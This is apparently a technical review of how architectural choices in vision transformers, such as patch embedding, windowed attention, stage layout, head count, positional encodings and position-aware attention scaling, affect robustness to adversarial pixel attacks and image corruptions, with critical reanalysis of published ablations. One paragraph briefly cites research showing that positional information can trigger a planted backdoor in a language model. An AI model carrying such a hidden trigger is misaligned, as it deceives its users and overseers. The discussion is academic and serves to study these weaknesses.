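They also found that T2T-ViT's accuracy under AutoAttack at a radius of 0.001 rises from 12.9% to 20.8% when the network has 24 transformer blocks instead of 14. They take this as a sign that transformer blocks improve robustness and the front end reduces it. But the deeper model is also wider and has 64 million parameters instead of 22 million, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the frequency test.

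Shao and colleagues tested a hybrid with convolution at the front, but it takes its patches from the feature maps of a ResNet-50, which is a whole CNN. The convolutional stem in the DeiT-Ti ablation is far lighter, and its effect under attack (0.9 points with FGSM, 0.6 with PGD) is too small to show whether it helps or hurts robustness.

Overlapping the patches made both DeiT-S and Swin-T more robust to corruptions. Tian and colleagues extended each patch in DeiT-S by $k$ pixels on every side, so that neighbouring patches overlapped, and kept the number of tokens the same. With $k = 1$, the patches grew from 16 by 16 pixels to 18 by 18, and the mCE fell from 54.6 to 52.4. Wider overlaps helped slightly less, giving 53.1 and 52.9. In Swin-T, the widest overlap worked best, lowering the mCE from 62.0 to 56.1.

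### Attention within local windows

Mao and colleagues gave DeiT-Ti windowed attention like Swin's, which saves computation. They concluded that this harms robustness, perhaps because it destroys long-range dependencies. Accuracy under FGSM fell from 22.3% to 21.0%, and the mCE rose from 71.1 to 76.9. But accuracy under PGD, reported in the appendix, rose from 6.2% to 9.0%.

The 9.0 seems to be in the right row. The appendix table lists the variants in the same order as the main one, and the text confirms one entry, the 4.7% for tokens-to-tokens. The row with the 9.0 also has the worst scores in the table on ImageNet-C and three other test sets, as one would expect of the variant with the lowest clean accuracy.

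The number could still be wrong, because every other transformer in the paper with an FGSM score between 20% and 23% has a PGD score between 4.5% and 7.1%. The next row also seems to contain a copying error. It lists 31.9% on ImageNet-Sketch for the model with convolution in its feed-forward network, which is exactly that model's FGSM score and is higher than the 30.0% of RVT-Ti, a considerably more accurate network.

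Alternatively, the 9.0 figure may be real but overstate how much windowed attention improves robustness. When Shao and colleagues switched from PGD to AutoAttack, Swin lost far more accuracy than the plain ViT. If windowed attention makes PGD a weaker attack, it would raise the PGD score even if the model were no harder to fool.

Even without the PGD figure, the evidence that local windows reduce robustness is weak. The local-window variant lost 3.1 points of clean accuracy, so some loss under attack was expected. A fairer comparison is with another DeiT-Ti from the same paper, which has global attention but only one head. Its clean accuracy is nearly identical (69.0%), but it scores lower under FGSM (17.6%) and PGD (4.3%) and has a worse mCE (79.5). Local windows therefore didn't make DeiT-Ti unusually fragile for a model with its clean accuracy.

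Swin-T is more accurate than DeiT-S on clean images (81.2% against 79.9%) but clearly worse under both attacks and on ImageNet-C. In *Understanding The Robustness in Vision Transformers*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2022) also found Swin-T less accurate than DeiT-S on corrupted images (55.4% against 58.1%). They suspect that when a window contains nothing useful, attention within it favours unimportant tokens. But Swin and DeiT differ in other ways too, so the windows may not explain the whole gap.

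### Stage layout

DeiT keeps its 14 by 14 grid of tokens from the first block to the last. Swin and PVT are more like a CNN, in that they start with a fine grid of tokens with few channels, then repeatedly merge neighbouring tokens and increase the number of channels. A run of blocks at one resolution is called a stage.

Mao and colleagues rearranged DeiT-Ti's twelve blocks into up to four stages, with grids of 56 by 56, 28 by 28, 14 by 14 and 7 by 7, and kept attention global throughout.

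| Variant | Blocks per stage, finest grid first | Clean (%) | FGSM (%) | PGD (%) | mCE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V1 (DeiT-Ti) | 0, 0, 12, 0 | 72.2 | 22.3 | 6.2 | 71.1 |
| V2 | 0, 0, 10, 2 | 74.8 | 24.3 | 6.8 | 66.9 |
| V3 | 0, 2, 10, 0 | 73.8 | 22.0 | 5.1 | 76.4 |
| V4 | 0, 2, 8, 2 | 76.4 | 22.3 | 4.5 | 71.5 |
| V5 | 2, 2, 8, 0 | 73.4 | 17.0 | 2.3 | 76.8 |
| V6 | 2, 2, 6, 2 | 76.4 | 17.5 | 1.9 | 71.6 |

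They concluded that blocks on a fine grid hurt robustness and that a coarse final stage helps a little. The results support the first conclusion well. Adding both fine stages to V1 gives V5, which is more accurate on clean images but has barely a third of V1's accuracy under PGD. V5 also needs more than twice the computation and over five times the memory.

Moving the last two blocks to the coarse grid improves robustness to corruptions but has roughly no effect on robustness to attacks. Three pairs in the table differ only in this change: V1 and V2, V3 and V4, and V5 and V6. In each pair, the move lowers the mCE by four to five points and raises accuracy under FGSM, though by only 0.3 points in one case. Under PGD, it raises accuracy in the first pair and lowers it in the other two, always by 0.6 points or less.

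These variants also change more than resolution. In the layouts the paper specifies, tokens are 48 numbers wide in the finest stage, which has a single attention head, and 384 wide in the coarsest. A transformer block of width $D$ has about $12D^2$ weights, so widening the last two blocks from 192 to 384 would add about 2.7 million parameters to DeiT-Ti's 5.7 million. V2's better mCE may be due as much to the extra parameters as to the coarser grid.

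V6 has the same layout as Swin-T, with 2, 2, 6 and 2 blocks, but no windows. It is more accurate than plain DeiT-Ti on clean images and much less accurate under attack, and Swin-T differs from DeiT-S in the same way. So the layout may be responsible for a good part of Swin's weakness against attacks, and the windows for less than people usually assume. On ImageNet-C, the windows do more harm than the layout. V6 is about level with DeiT-Ti, while the windowed variant is almost six points worse.

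PVT fits too. It also starts on a fine grid, and PVT-Tiny keeps only 0.5% accuracy under PGD.

### Number of heads

Attention heads split a token's channels between them, so adding heads leaves fewer channels for each. DeiT-Ti normally has three heads of 64 channels. Mao and colleagues trained it with six other head counts, keeping the total at 192 channels.

| Heads | Channels per head | Clean (%) | FGSM (%) | PGD (%) | mCE |
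| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 192 | 69.0 | 17.6 | 4.3 | 79.5 |
| 2 | 96 | 71.7 | 21.4 | 6.1 | 72.9 |
| 4 | 48 | 73.1 | 22.8 | 7.1 | 69.0 |
| 6 | 32 | 73.4 | 24.6 | 7.7 | 68.5 |
| 8 | 24 | 73.9 | 25.2 | 8.2 | 67.7 |
| 12 | 16 | 73.5 | 24.7 | 8.0 | 68.2 |

All four measures improve up to eight heads and get slightly worse at twelve. Mao and colleagues think that more heads supply more complete information about the image until the extra heads become redundant. Clean accuracy follows the same pattern as the other measures, so a simpler reading is that eight heads make a better classifier, which is therefore more robust.

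Zhou and colleagues, who designed the fully attentional network (FAN), ran a similar test of robustness to corruptions. They also found that robustness improves with more heads at a fixed total width, but clean accuracy fell as the heads got narrower, and they found the best trade-off at 32 channels per head. For DeiT-Ti that means six heads. Six and eight heads score within a point of each other on every measure, so the two studies don't really disagree, and the exact number evidently matters little near the optimum. The FAN models themselves have 48 to 56 channels per head.

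### From the parts to RVT

The Robust Vision Transformer (RVT) combines the five design choices that improved robustness: a convolutional stem, a stage layout without fine grids, a suitable number of heads, convolution in the feed-forward network, and average pooling in place of the class token. Mao and colleagues justify combining them by saying that the effects add up.

The table below uses the paper's figures to check whether the separate gains add up. The first row sums the gains over DeiT-Ti, using V2 for the layout and eight attention heads. The second row gives RVT-Ti's actual gain.

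| | Clean | FGSM | PGD | mCE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of the five separate changes | +7.6 | +21.5 | +15.5 | −16.7 |
| RVT-Ti compared with DeiT-Ti | +6.2 | +12.5 | +5.5 | −12.9 |

RVT-Ti's gains in clean accuracy and corruption robustness are about four fifths of the sum of the gains from the separate changes, but its gain under PGD is only about a third of the sum. Its 11.7% accuracy under PGD is lower than the 12.7% that DeiT-Ti reached with only the convolution in its feed-forward network, and the 12.0% it reached with only average pooling. Either those two changes have much the same effect, so that having both is little better than having one, or something else in RVT-Ti cancels part of their benefit. Removing one part at a time from the finished RVT would show which explanation is right, but the paper's ablations on RVT cover only position-aware attention scaling and patch-wise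 augmentation, the two later additions that turn RVT into RVT*.

Tian and colleagues' ImageNet-C results also show that the gains from separate changes don't fully add up. Overlapping patches and convolution in the feed-forward network each lowered DeiT-S's mCE by a bit over two points, and using both lowered it by 2.3. They describe this as a further improvement, but it is only a tenth of a point better than the best single change. In Swin-T, the separate gains were 5.9 and 6.7 points, and the joint gain was 7.9.

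As a finished design, RVT still does well against its competitors:

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Clean (%) | FGSM (%) | PGD (%) | mCE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeiT-Ti | 5.7 | 72.2 | 22.3 | 6.2 | 71.1 |
| PVT-Tiny | 13.2 | 75.0 | 10.0 | 0.5 | 79.6 |
| RVT-Ti | 8.6 | 78.4 | 34.8 | 11.7 | 58.2 |
| DeiT-S | 22.1 | 79.9 | 40.7 | 16.7 | 54.6 |
| Swin-T | 28.3 | 81.2 | 33.7 | 7.3 | 62.0 |
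| PVT-Small | 24.5 | 79.9 | 26.6 | 3.1 | 66.9 |
| RVT-S | 22.1 | 81.7 | 51.3 | 26.2 | 50.1 |

RVT-Ti has 50% more parameters than DeiT-Ti, so the tiny models aren't a fair match. RVT-S and DeiT-S are the same size and need almost the same computation. RVT-S is better by 10.6 points under FGSM, 9.5 under PGD and 4.5 on the mCE, and its clean accuracy is 1.8 points higher. This is good evidence that architecture alone can make a normally trained network harder to fool with these two attacks.

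At 86 million parameters, the lead over DeiT shrinks to about six points under each attack and 1.2 points on mCE. Swin also no longer trails DeiT under attack at that size. Swin-B beats DeiT-B under FGSM (49.2% against 46.4%) and ties with it under PGD at 21.3%, though its mCE is still about six points worse.

### Would stronger attacks change the ranking?

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of these ablations with AutoAttack, or even with a longer run of PGD. One may exist, but for now every adversarial figure for the separate parts of RVT comes from one study, which used attacks that were weak even in 2021. In *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, Mahmood, Mahmood and van Dijk (2021) attacked normally trained ViTs with APGD, the self-tuning form of PGD included in AutoAttack. Accuracy fell to 0% on ImageNet and both CIFAR datasets at the perturbation sizes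 they chose.

More attack steps might change the ranking of the variants as their accuracy falls. The tokens-to-tokens embedding was the best of its group under one step (FGSM) but the worst under five (PGD). Convolution in the feed-forward network and average pooling gave the largest gains in the study. Those gains remained under PGD, which is encouraging, although five steps is not many.

Running AutoAttack on the six networks in the first table would take little compute by current standards. The attack would need a radius smaller than 1/255, such as 0.001, at which Shao and colleagues could still measure differences in robustness between normally trained networks.

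## Do positional embeddings make the model more robust?

Self-attention ignores the order of its inputs. Without a position signal, shuffling the 196 patch tokens leaves each token's query, key and value unchanged, so the class token receives the same weighted average. The ViT therefore classifies an unordered collection of patches. Mao and colleagues trained DeiT-Ti without a position signal and it reached 68.3% on ImageNet, against 72.2% with the usual learned embedding, so patch content alone is enough for most of the accuracy. The embedding matters more under attack and corruption, but some of that effect comes from the lower clean accuracy without it.

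### Where the position signal enters

The learned embedding of a standard ViT is absolute: the network adds a vector $p_i$ to the patch's token once, before the first block. A sinusoidal embedding enters at the same point, but a formula fixes its values: sines and cosines of the position at many wavelengths, usually computed separately for rows and columns. In both cases content and position share one vector. Write $u_i$ for the token before the addition, and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ for the matrices that produce queries and keys. Leaving out layer normalisation, the first block's attention logits are

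$$\frac{(u_i+p_i)^\top W_Q W_K^\top (u_j+p_j)}{\sqrt d}$$

so the match between two tokens depends on their contents, their places, and products of one with the other. The values contain $p_i$ too.

Relative encodings leave the tokens alone and change the logits in every attention layer. The classic version learns a vector $r_{j-i}$ for each offset between two positions and adds it to the key:

$$\frac{q_i^\top (k_j + r_{j-i})}{\sqrt d}$$

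Swin uses a simpler form, with one learned number per offset. ALiBi (attention with linear biases), which comes from language models, subtracts a multiple of the distance between two tokens from their logit, so nearby tokens get more weight. It has no learned values for individual offsets.

Rotary encoding (RoPE) also works inside every layer. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and turns each pair through an angle proportional to the token's position. If $R_i$ is the rotation for position $i$, then

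$$(R_i q_i)^\top (R_j k_j) = q_i^\top R_{j-i}\, k_j$$

and only the offset survives in the dot product. The values stay unrotated.

An input-conditioned encoding computes its position signal from the image. Conditional positional encoding (CPE), the version in the RVT study, runs a small convolution over the grid of tokens and adds the result to the tokens. The zeros padding the edge of the grid let the convolution distinguish the border from the centre.

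### Five versions of DeiT-Ti

Mao and colleagues trained DeiT-Ti normally, once with each of four positional encodings and once with none. They again attacked the models with FGSM and five-step PGD at 1/255. The table also includes ImageNet-A, a set of unmodified photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassifies. The last two rows come from other ablations in the study, which changed DeiT-Ti's attention but not its encoding.

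| DeiT-Ti with | Clean (%) | mCE (lower is better) | FGSM (%) | PGD (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | Sketch (%) | ImageNet-A (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No encoding | 68.3 | 82.4 | 15.8 | 3.6 | 24.3 | 12.0 | 5.2 |
| Learned absolute | 72.2 | 71.1 | 22.3 | 6.2 | 32.6 | 20.3 | 7.3 |
| Sinusoidal | 72.0 | 71.9 | 21.9 | 5.9 | 31.4 | 20.2 | 7.0 |
| Learned relative | 71.8 | 71.6 | 22.3 | 6.1 | 32.5 | 18.6 | 7.6 |
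| Input-conditioned | 72.4 | 72.5 | 21.5 | 5.3 | 31.0 | 18.0 | 6.8 |
| One attention head | 69.0 | 79.5 | 17.6 | 4.3 | 28.1 | 15.9 | 5.1 |
| Local windows | 69.1 | 76.9 | 21.0 | 9.0 | 28.7 | 16.6 | 4.8 |

Any positional encoding is much better than none. Under FGSM, the network without positions keeps 23% of its clean accuracy (15.8 of 68.3), while the one with learned positions keeps 31% (22.3 of 72.2). They keep 5% and 9% respectively under PGD, and 18% and 28% on sketches.

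Dividing by clean accuracy doesn't fully remove its influence, because weaker classifiers often keep a smaller share of it too. The one-head and local-window models are a better comparison because they have positional embeddings but lost about three points of clean accuracy for other reasons. Under FGSM, the network without positional embeddings is 1.8 points worse than the one-head model and 5.2 points worse than the local-window model. So at roughly equal clean accuracy, between a quarter and four fifths of the 6.5-point FGSM loss remains. That range is too wide to say how much positional embeddings help against attacks, though both comparisons suggest that they do help.

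The result is clearer on images in unusual styles. Removing positional embeddings lowers accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch by 8.3 points, and the drop is still 3.9 or 4.6 points in the two matched comparisons. The figures for ImageNet-R are nearly the same. About half of the loss therefore seems specific to position, which fits Mao and colleagues' explanation that positions help the network learn shapes. A sketch has an outline but little texture, and a model without positional embeddings has no information about how the patches that form the outline are arranged.

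The type of encoding matters far less. Learned absolute, sinusoidal and relative encodings are within 0.4 points of each other under both attacks and within 0.8 on the mCE. These differences are too small to rank the encodings with only one training run each.

The input-conditioned encoding has the highest clean accuracy of the four and the worst score on all six robustness tests. Mao and colleagues put this down to a position signal that changes too easily with the input. This makes sense, since an attacker who can only change pixels can't alter the other three encodings, which are the same for every image. But the difference from the learned embedding is less than a point under either attack. CPE is also much the same operation as the convolution in the feed-forward network, which gave DeiT-Ti its largest gain. Dependence on the input can't be very harmful in itself. (Mao and colleagues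 nonetheless took the result as a reason to design a new encoding, position-aware attention scaling.)

Adding the learned embedding in more than one block improves robustness slightly, if at all. In RVT-Ti, accuracy under FGSM was 34.1% with the embedding in one block, 34.6% with it in five and 34.8% with it in ten.

In *LookHere* (2024), ViTs whose position encoding restricts each attention head to a fixed direction across the image withstood adversarial attacks better than ViTs with other encodings, including two-dimensional rotary encoding. Their heads were also measurably more diverse, which the paper suggests explains the improvement. However, the restriction changes the attention pattern as well as the position signal, so position may have contributed little to the improvement.

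### Shuffling the patches

Positional embeddings could help because they encode where each patch lies, or just because they are extra trainable inputs. In *Positional Encodings Anchor Spatial Structure in Vision Transformers*, Mannes (2026) separated these possibilities by shuffling the patch tokens into a new random order at every training step while keeping the positional embeddings in place. The network still had its embeddings, but none was tied to a particular place in the image.

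All the networks were small ViTs with about 22 million parameters, trained normally and from scratch for 60 epochs on ImageNet-100, a hundred-class subset of ImageNet. Mannes averaged results over four training runs per condition and tested on images damaged by either severe JPEG compression (quality 5) or a milder Gaussian blur. The fragility score is the share of clean accuracy lost, or one minus retention.

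| Position signal | Clean accuracy (%) | Fragility, JPEG | Fragility, blur |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rotary | 69.0 | 0.299 | 0.147 |
| Sinusoidal | 65.7 | 0.435 | 0.208 |
| Learned absolute | 64.1 | 0.435 | 0.184 |
| Learned absolute, shuffled in training | 56.0 | 0.630 | 0.243 |
| None | 56.8 | 0.646 | 0.298 |

(The main text rounds the JPEG fragility of the last two up to about 0.66.) On heavily compressed images, the rotary network reaches 48% accuracy, the network with learned embeddings 36% and the one with no encoding 20%. Shuffled embeddings are almost as bad as none under JPEG compression, so the extra parameters alone don't help much. Under blur, the extra parameters seem to help a little, which Mannes doesn't explain.

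Mannes also examined how the networks use position, by measuring the rank correlation between $S_{ij}$, the cosine similarity of tokens $i$ and $j$ in a layer, and $-D_{ij}$, where $D_{ij}$ is the distance between their patches on the grid. The correlation is high when nearby tokens are more alike than distant ones. Even in an untrained network it is 0.57 to 0.64, because neighbouring patches of a photograph look similar. Shuffling the patches at test time, while leaving the positional vectors in place, removes that effect. The correlation then dropped to nearly zero in networks with no encoding or with shuffled training, but all three normal encodings restored a good part of it.

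Learned and sinusoidal embeddings restored position information within the first few layers, while rotary encoding restored it gradually. Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026), in *What DINO Saw*, found a similar contrast in two published models trained on unlabelled images. In DINOv2, which has learned embeddings, position information is strongest early and then declines. In DINOv3, which uses a form of rotary encoding, it grows with depth. Mannes speculates that this growth keeps the later layers of rotary networks better anchored and so makes them less fragile.

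Mannes also multiplied the learned embeddings by a factor $\alpha$ at test time. As $\alpha$ fell from 1 to 0.4, JPEG fragility rose from 0.43 to 0.63, and the recovery of spatial structure after the first block fell to zero. Reducing $\alpha$ further to 0.1 raised fragility only to 0.65, about the level of a network with no positional encoding. Mannes takes this as a sign that robustness depends on the spatial structure. In a single run with sinusoidal embeddings, the decline was smoother and had no such threshold.

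The evidence for that link is weaker than it looks because clean accuracy also differs between the networks. From the rotary to the learned absolute network, clean accuracy falls by 5.0 points and JPEG fragility rises by 0.136. From learned absolute to no encoding, accuracy falls by another 7.2 points and fragility rises by 0.211. In both cases, fragility rises by just under 0.03 for each point of clean accuracy lost, as it might if more accurate classifiers were less fragile regardless of what made them more accurate. The sinusoidal network doesn't quite fit this pattern, since it is 1.6 points more accurate than the learned one and no less fragile. Mannes argues that the fragility differences are too large for accuracy to explain, but the experiment has no control with a normal encoding and poor accuracy, like the one-head DeiT-Ti.

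Scaling the embeddings has the same problem, because the reported results don't include clean accuracy at each $\alpha$. It also gives the network inputs unlike any it saw in training, which could harm performance on its own. Mannes acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of spatial structure from that of signal strength.

Mannes's findings cover one small architecture and two kinds of damage, and Mannes makes no claim about adversarial attacks. Like the mCE results from DeiT-Ti, the findings show that a network handles corruptions much better with positional information than without it. The advantage of rotary encoding is a new finding, since Mao and colleagues didn't test it. That advantage may arise only because rotary encoding is quicker to learn from a small dataset, and repeating the experiment on full ImageNet would help show whether it lasts.

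### A bound that seems to show the opposite

He and Xing (2026) concluded in *Impact of Positional Encoding* that a trainable positional encoding makes a transformer more vulnerable to attack. They studied a transformer with one layer and one head on in-context regression. Each prompt contains $t$ examples $(x_k, y_k)$ of a linear rule $y = \mu^\top x$, followed by a new $x$ whose $y$ the network has to predict. The rule is different in every prompt, so the network must infer it from the examples.

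The quantity they analysed is the generalisation gap, which is the loss on new prompts minus the loss on the training prompts. They bounded it using Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well the functions that a network can express are able to fit random labels. With $m$ training prompts and inputs of dimension $d$, the encoding adds these terms to the complexity bound:

$$\text{no attack: } \frac{C\sqrt d}{\sqrt m} \qquad\qquad \text{under attack: } L_h\,\frac{C(\sqrt d+\epsilon)}{\sqrt m}$$

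Here $C$ limits how much the encoding can change the linear rule that the network effectively applies, $\epsilon$ is the Euclidean size of the perturbation to the whole prompt, and $L_h$ is a factor that grows with $\epsilon$. The extra term is larger under attack, so He and Xing infer that transformers with a positional encoding are more vulnerable.

The true value can be far below an upper bound, so a model with a higher bound can still have a smaller gap. He and Xing also treat the network with an encoding as the network without one plus a correction, then add the complexity of the correction to the total, so the network with the encoding always gets the higher bound. That step isn't specific to position, and the same reasoning would give a higher bound to almost any added trainable part, including the convolution that made DeiT-Ti so much harder to attack.

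Adding a positional encoding can't lower a network's complexity, because the network can set the encoding to zero and so still express every function it could express without one. Whether training uses the extra freedom is an empirical question.

In He and Xing's simulations, which used $d = 5$, 309 training prompts and six runs per setting, the gap was larger with a trainable encoding at all ten prompt lengths they tabulated. At 30 examples, it was 0.81 with the encoding, 0.68 without, and 0.66 with rotary encoding, which has no trainable parameters. From 12 examples onwards, the trainable encoding added between 0.10 and 0.16 to the gap, roughly the constant increase that the bound suggests. The gap was also larger with the encoding under 40-step PGD at $\epsilon$ = 0.02. However, an $\epsilon$ that small adds less than 1% to $\sqrt d$ in the formula, so any sizeable amplification would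 have to come from $L_h$.

These results are compatible with those from image classifiers. The position of a patch in a photograph is informative, but the order of the examples is irrelevant to the regression task, as He and Xing point out. A positional encoding therefore only gives the network something to ignore in that task. They also multiplied the encoding's usual starting values by 25 to bring them to the scale of the content.

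A smaller generalisation gap also doesn't guarantee fewer mistakes on new images. A classifier with 10% training error and a gap of 15 points mislabels 25% of new images, while one with 25% training error and a gap of 5 points mislabels 30%. DeiT-Ti without positional embeddings may well have a smaller gap, but it labels fewer attacked images correctly.

The closest test of He and Xing's claim on images is the comparison between learned and sinusoidal embeddings in DeiT-Ti, because only the learned ones are trainable. The learned embedding scored slightly higher under both FGSM (22.3% against 21.9%) and PGD (6.2% against 5.9%). It has about 38,000 of the network's 5.7 million parameters, and the training set has over a million images, so it is unlikely to cause much overfitting. He and Xing's concern would be more plausible with a few hundred training images.

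### Attacks on the position signal

DeiT-Ti's accuracy with a relative positional encoding was the same under FGSM as with the learned absolute one, and 0.1 points lower under PGD. In principle, a relative encoding should make the model more robust because it keeps position out of the tokens. An absolute embedding is fixed, but it shares a vector with the patch's content, so an attacker who perturbs pixels might be able to make a patch in one place resemble a patch in another. These results don't rule that out, but they give no evidence that attackers benefit from the shared vector.

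An attacker needs access to the model, not just its input, to change the embeddings directly. He and Xing cite one study of this weakness, *PE-Attack* (Gao and colleagues, 2024), which concerns transformers in general. The threat seems secondary for an image classifier, because someone who can rewrite the positional vectors can usually rewrite the other weights too.

*AdPE* (2023) perturbs positional embeddings in order to train a better network. The method belongs to masked pre-training, in which a ViT learns by filling in hidden patches. Much as in adversarial training, one step looks for a small perturbation $a$ of the positional embeddings $p$ that raises the loss, and the next updates the weights $\theta$ to lower it:

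$$\min_{\theta,\,p}\ \max_{\|a\|<\epsilon}\ L(p+a;\ \theta)$$

*Adversarial Pretraining of Self-Supervised Deep Networks* (2022), a survey that covers the method, explains that a network can often predict a hidden patch from its immediate neighbours, and that distorting the positions makes this shortcut unreliable, so the network has to learn from the wider image. Perturbing the coordinates of relative encodings worked best of the four variants. The method is meant to produce better features, which is a different goal from robustness to perturbed pixels.

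*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) shows that positional information can trigger a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a language model. The attacker doesn't need to put any special words in the text. This probably doesn't carry over to a standard ViT. Texts differ in length, so the positions they fill can act as a trigger, but every 224 by 224 image fills the same 196 positions. A ViT that accepts images of different sizes might be more vulnerable.

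Mao et al. and Mannes trained their networks without adversarial training, so their comparisons can't show which encoding is best for a model that must withstand perturbations of 4/255. Testing that would require adversarially training the same ViT with each encoding and running AutoAttack on the trained models.

### Rotations and flips

Rotating or flipping an image moves its content to different patches, so the type of encoding might matter more here. A horizontal flip pairs the same object with different absolute embeddings, and it reverses the sign of the horizontal offsets used by relative and rotary encodings. An encoding that depends only on distance, such as a two-dimensional ALiBi, stays the same, because flips and quarter turns preserve the distances between patches. The image inside each patch still changes, so even a network with this encoding isn't fully invariant. ImageNet training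 also usually includes random horizontal flips, which teach the network to tolerate them with any encoding.

In *Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations*, Santomauro, Portinale and Leonardi (2026) compared learned absolute embeddings with simPE, an encoding built from the similarities between patch tokens. They trained a four-layer ViT on upright images only, then rotated the test images.

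| Dataset | Rotation | simPE (%) | Learned absolute (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arrows (4 directions) | 5° | 99.5 | 98.0 |
| Arrows (4 directions) | 25° | 82.5 | 33.5 |
| Digits | 15° | 86.2 | 66.3 |
| Digits | 45° | 31.5 | 12.0 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 5° | 84.7 | 76.7 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 30° | 23.8 | 32.8 |
| Shapes | 15° | 97.3 | 76.8 |
| Shapes | 45° | 63.5 | 69.8 |

simPE is clearly better at small angles, by almost 50 points for arrows at 25°. At larger angles the order reverses on clothing and shapes. Santomauro and colleagues don't report accuracy on upright test images, so part of the eight-point lead on clothing at 5° may have nothing to do with rotation. The arrow accuracies are also all multiples of 0.5%, which would be a strange coincidence with the stated 4,000 test images per angle and suggests a much smaller test.

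They also prove that simPE changes only a little under small rotations, but the proof doesn't explain these results. It covers rotating each token as a vector in feature space, which isn't what happens to the tokens when someone turns a photograph. And by the measure in the proof, the learned embedding is perfectly stable because it doesn't depend on the image, yet it failed sooner in the experiment. A more likely reason is that the network had learned to associate certain content with certain places.

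Pawlowsky and colleagues found a related problem in microscopy images, where no direction or location is special. They trained a linear model to predict a patch's coordinates from its DINOv2 features, and it reached an $R^2$ of about 0.8 or more even though the images were uniform. Some feature channels were almost pure gradients across the image, which spoils segmentation. DINOv3 had the same problem despite its rotary encoding, while supervised models, including DeiT, had much less of it. In earlier work, averaging features over flipped and rotated copies had helped only partly, because it can't remove a bias that is symmetric about the centre. Pawlowsky and colleagues instead replaced the positional encodings with a distance-based ALiBi and fine-tuned the models, which reduced the bias and largely preserved performance on standard segmentation benchmarks.

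## What does position-aware attention scaling add?

Position-aware attention scaling (PAAS) adds position information by multiplying the attention logits. Mao and colleagues designed it for RVT*, which also adds a new kind of data augmentation to RVT. In 2021, they trained RVT* normally and again attacked it with FGSM and five-step PGD at 1/255.

### From one constant to a matrix

Standard attention divides every query-key product by the same number, $\sqrt d$. PAAS gives each pair of positions its own scale. It uses a learned matrix $W_p$ with one row and one column per token, and multiplies element by element (written $\odot$):

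$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(QK^\top \odot \frac{W_p}{\sqrt d}\right)V$$

Position-aware attention scaling multiplies the ordinary logit for each pair of positions, $s_{ij} = q_i^\top k_j/\sqrt d$, by $w_{ij}$, the corresponding entry of $W_p$. Setting every $w_{ij}$ to 1 gives standard attention. Unlike $s_{ij}$, which changes with the image, $w_{ij}$ depends only on the two positions.

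Since the factors differ between pairs, shuffling the patches now changes the output, and the network can learn about position from $W_p$ alone. Mao and colleagues therefore removed the positional embedding from RVT* and put PAAS in the first ten blocks. RVT's convolutions also provide information about the image's layout, so this design doesn't test PAAS as the only source of position information.

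*Improve Transformer Models with Better Relative Position Embeddings* (2020) had already used multiplication in language models, scaling the query-key product by one learned number for each distance between two words. PAAS has a separate number for every pair of positions, so it can also distinguish left from right and the centre of the image from its edge.

The formula lets the factors take any value, including negative ones. But *robust models*, a public code file that appears to contain RVT's attention layer, passes them through a sigmoid. This keeps each factor between 0 and 1, so the scaling can only shrink the logits. The network can compensate by learning larger queries and keys, so a factor's effect depends on how much it shrinks one pair's logit relative to the others.

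### Is it a mask?

Mao and colleagues argue that an adversarial image activates many unrelated regions and makes the attention map noisy. They describe $W_p$ as a soft mask whose small entries suppress the irrelevant positions.

To check this, suppose a token attends to three others with logits 4, 2 and −2, and an attack raises the second logit to 5.

| Case | Logits | Weight on token 1 (%) | Token 2 (%) | Token 3 (%) |
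| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean image | 4, 2, −2 | 87.9 | 11.9 | 0.2 |
| Attacked | 4, 5, −2 | 26.9 | 73.1 | 0.1 |
| Attacked, factor 0.2 on token 2 | 4, 1, −2 | 95.0 | 4.7 | 0.2 |
| Attacked, factor 0.2 on tokens 2 and 3 | 4, 1, −0.4 | 94.2 | 4.7 | 1.2 |

The attack captures 73% of the weight, and a factor of 0.2 on that pair cuts it to about 5%, which is consistent with the claim. But the same factor raises the third pair's logit from −2 to −0.4, which increases the token's weight about fivefold instead of masking it.

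Before the softmax normalises the row, PAAS changes a pair's share from $e^{s}$ to $e^{ws}$, multiplying it by $e^{(w-1)s}$. When $w$ is below 1, this lowers the share of a positive logit and raises the share of a negative one. A small factor pulls either logit towards zero, which isn't a low score when many of the other logits are negative.

Tokens whose logits are shrunk to 0 can still get most of the attention weight when there are many of them. If one logit in a row of 196 stays at 4 and the factors shrink the other 195 to 0, the token with the logit of 4 gets e^4/(e^4 + 195) = 54.6/(54.6 + 195), or about 22% of the weight. The 195 supposedly masked tokens share the remaining 78%. The one token would need a logit of about 7.5 to get 90%.

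Wu, Wu and Huang (2020) recognised the sign problem in *DA-Transformer*, where they scaled attention in a text model by the distance between words. They set negative logits to zero before multiplying, so that a larger factor can never lower a weight and a smaller one can never raise it. PAAS doesn't include this step. Zeroing the logits also has a drawback, because the third token in the example would have a logit of 0 whatever its factor and would receive 1.7% of the weight instead of 0.2%. Wu and colleagues point out that a model can offset this by making its other logits larger. They tested accuracy on text, but not under attack.

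Adding a learned number to each logit, as Swin does, avoids the sign problem because adding a negative number always lowers the weight. But multiplying by a factor between 0 and 1 has one advantage over adding, which is that it shrinks the change an attack makes to the logit. Subtracting 4 from the second logit gives the same attacked logit as the factor of 0.2 does, namely 1. On the clean image, though, the token gets 0.2% of the weight with subtraction and 2.7% with the factor. The attack therefore increases the token's weight 19-fold with subtraction and less than twofold with the factor.

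This is because the factor shrinks the attacker's change along with the logit. If the attack adds 3 to the logit, a factor of 0.2 reduces that change to 0.6. The same holds for negative logits, so "damping" describes a small factor's effect better than "masking".

Damping by position has limits. The factors are the same for every image, so damping attention to the background in one photograph also damps attention to the subject in another if it's in the same place. They also damp ordinary changes in content as much as adversarial ones. Mao and colleagues learned the factors from images without attacks, so nothing in training directly rewarded small factors where an attacker would do most damage. The factors might still end up small for pairs that are rarely informative, such as opposite corners, which would leave an attacker with fewer options.

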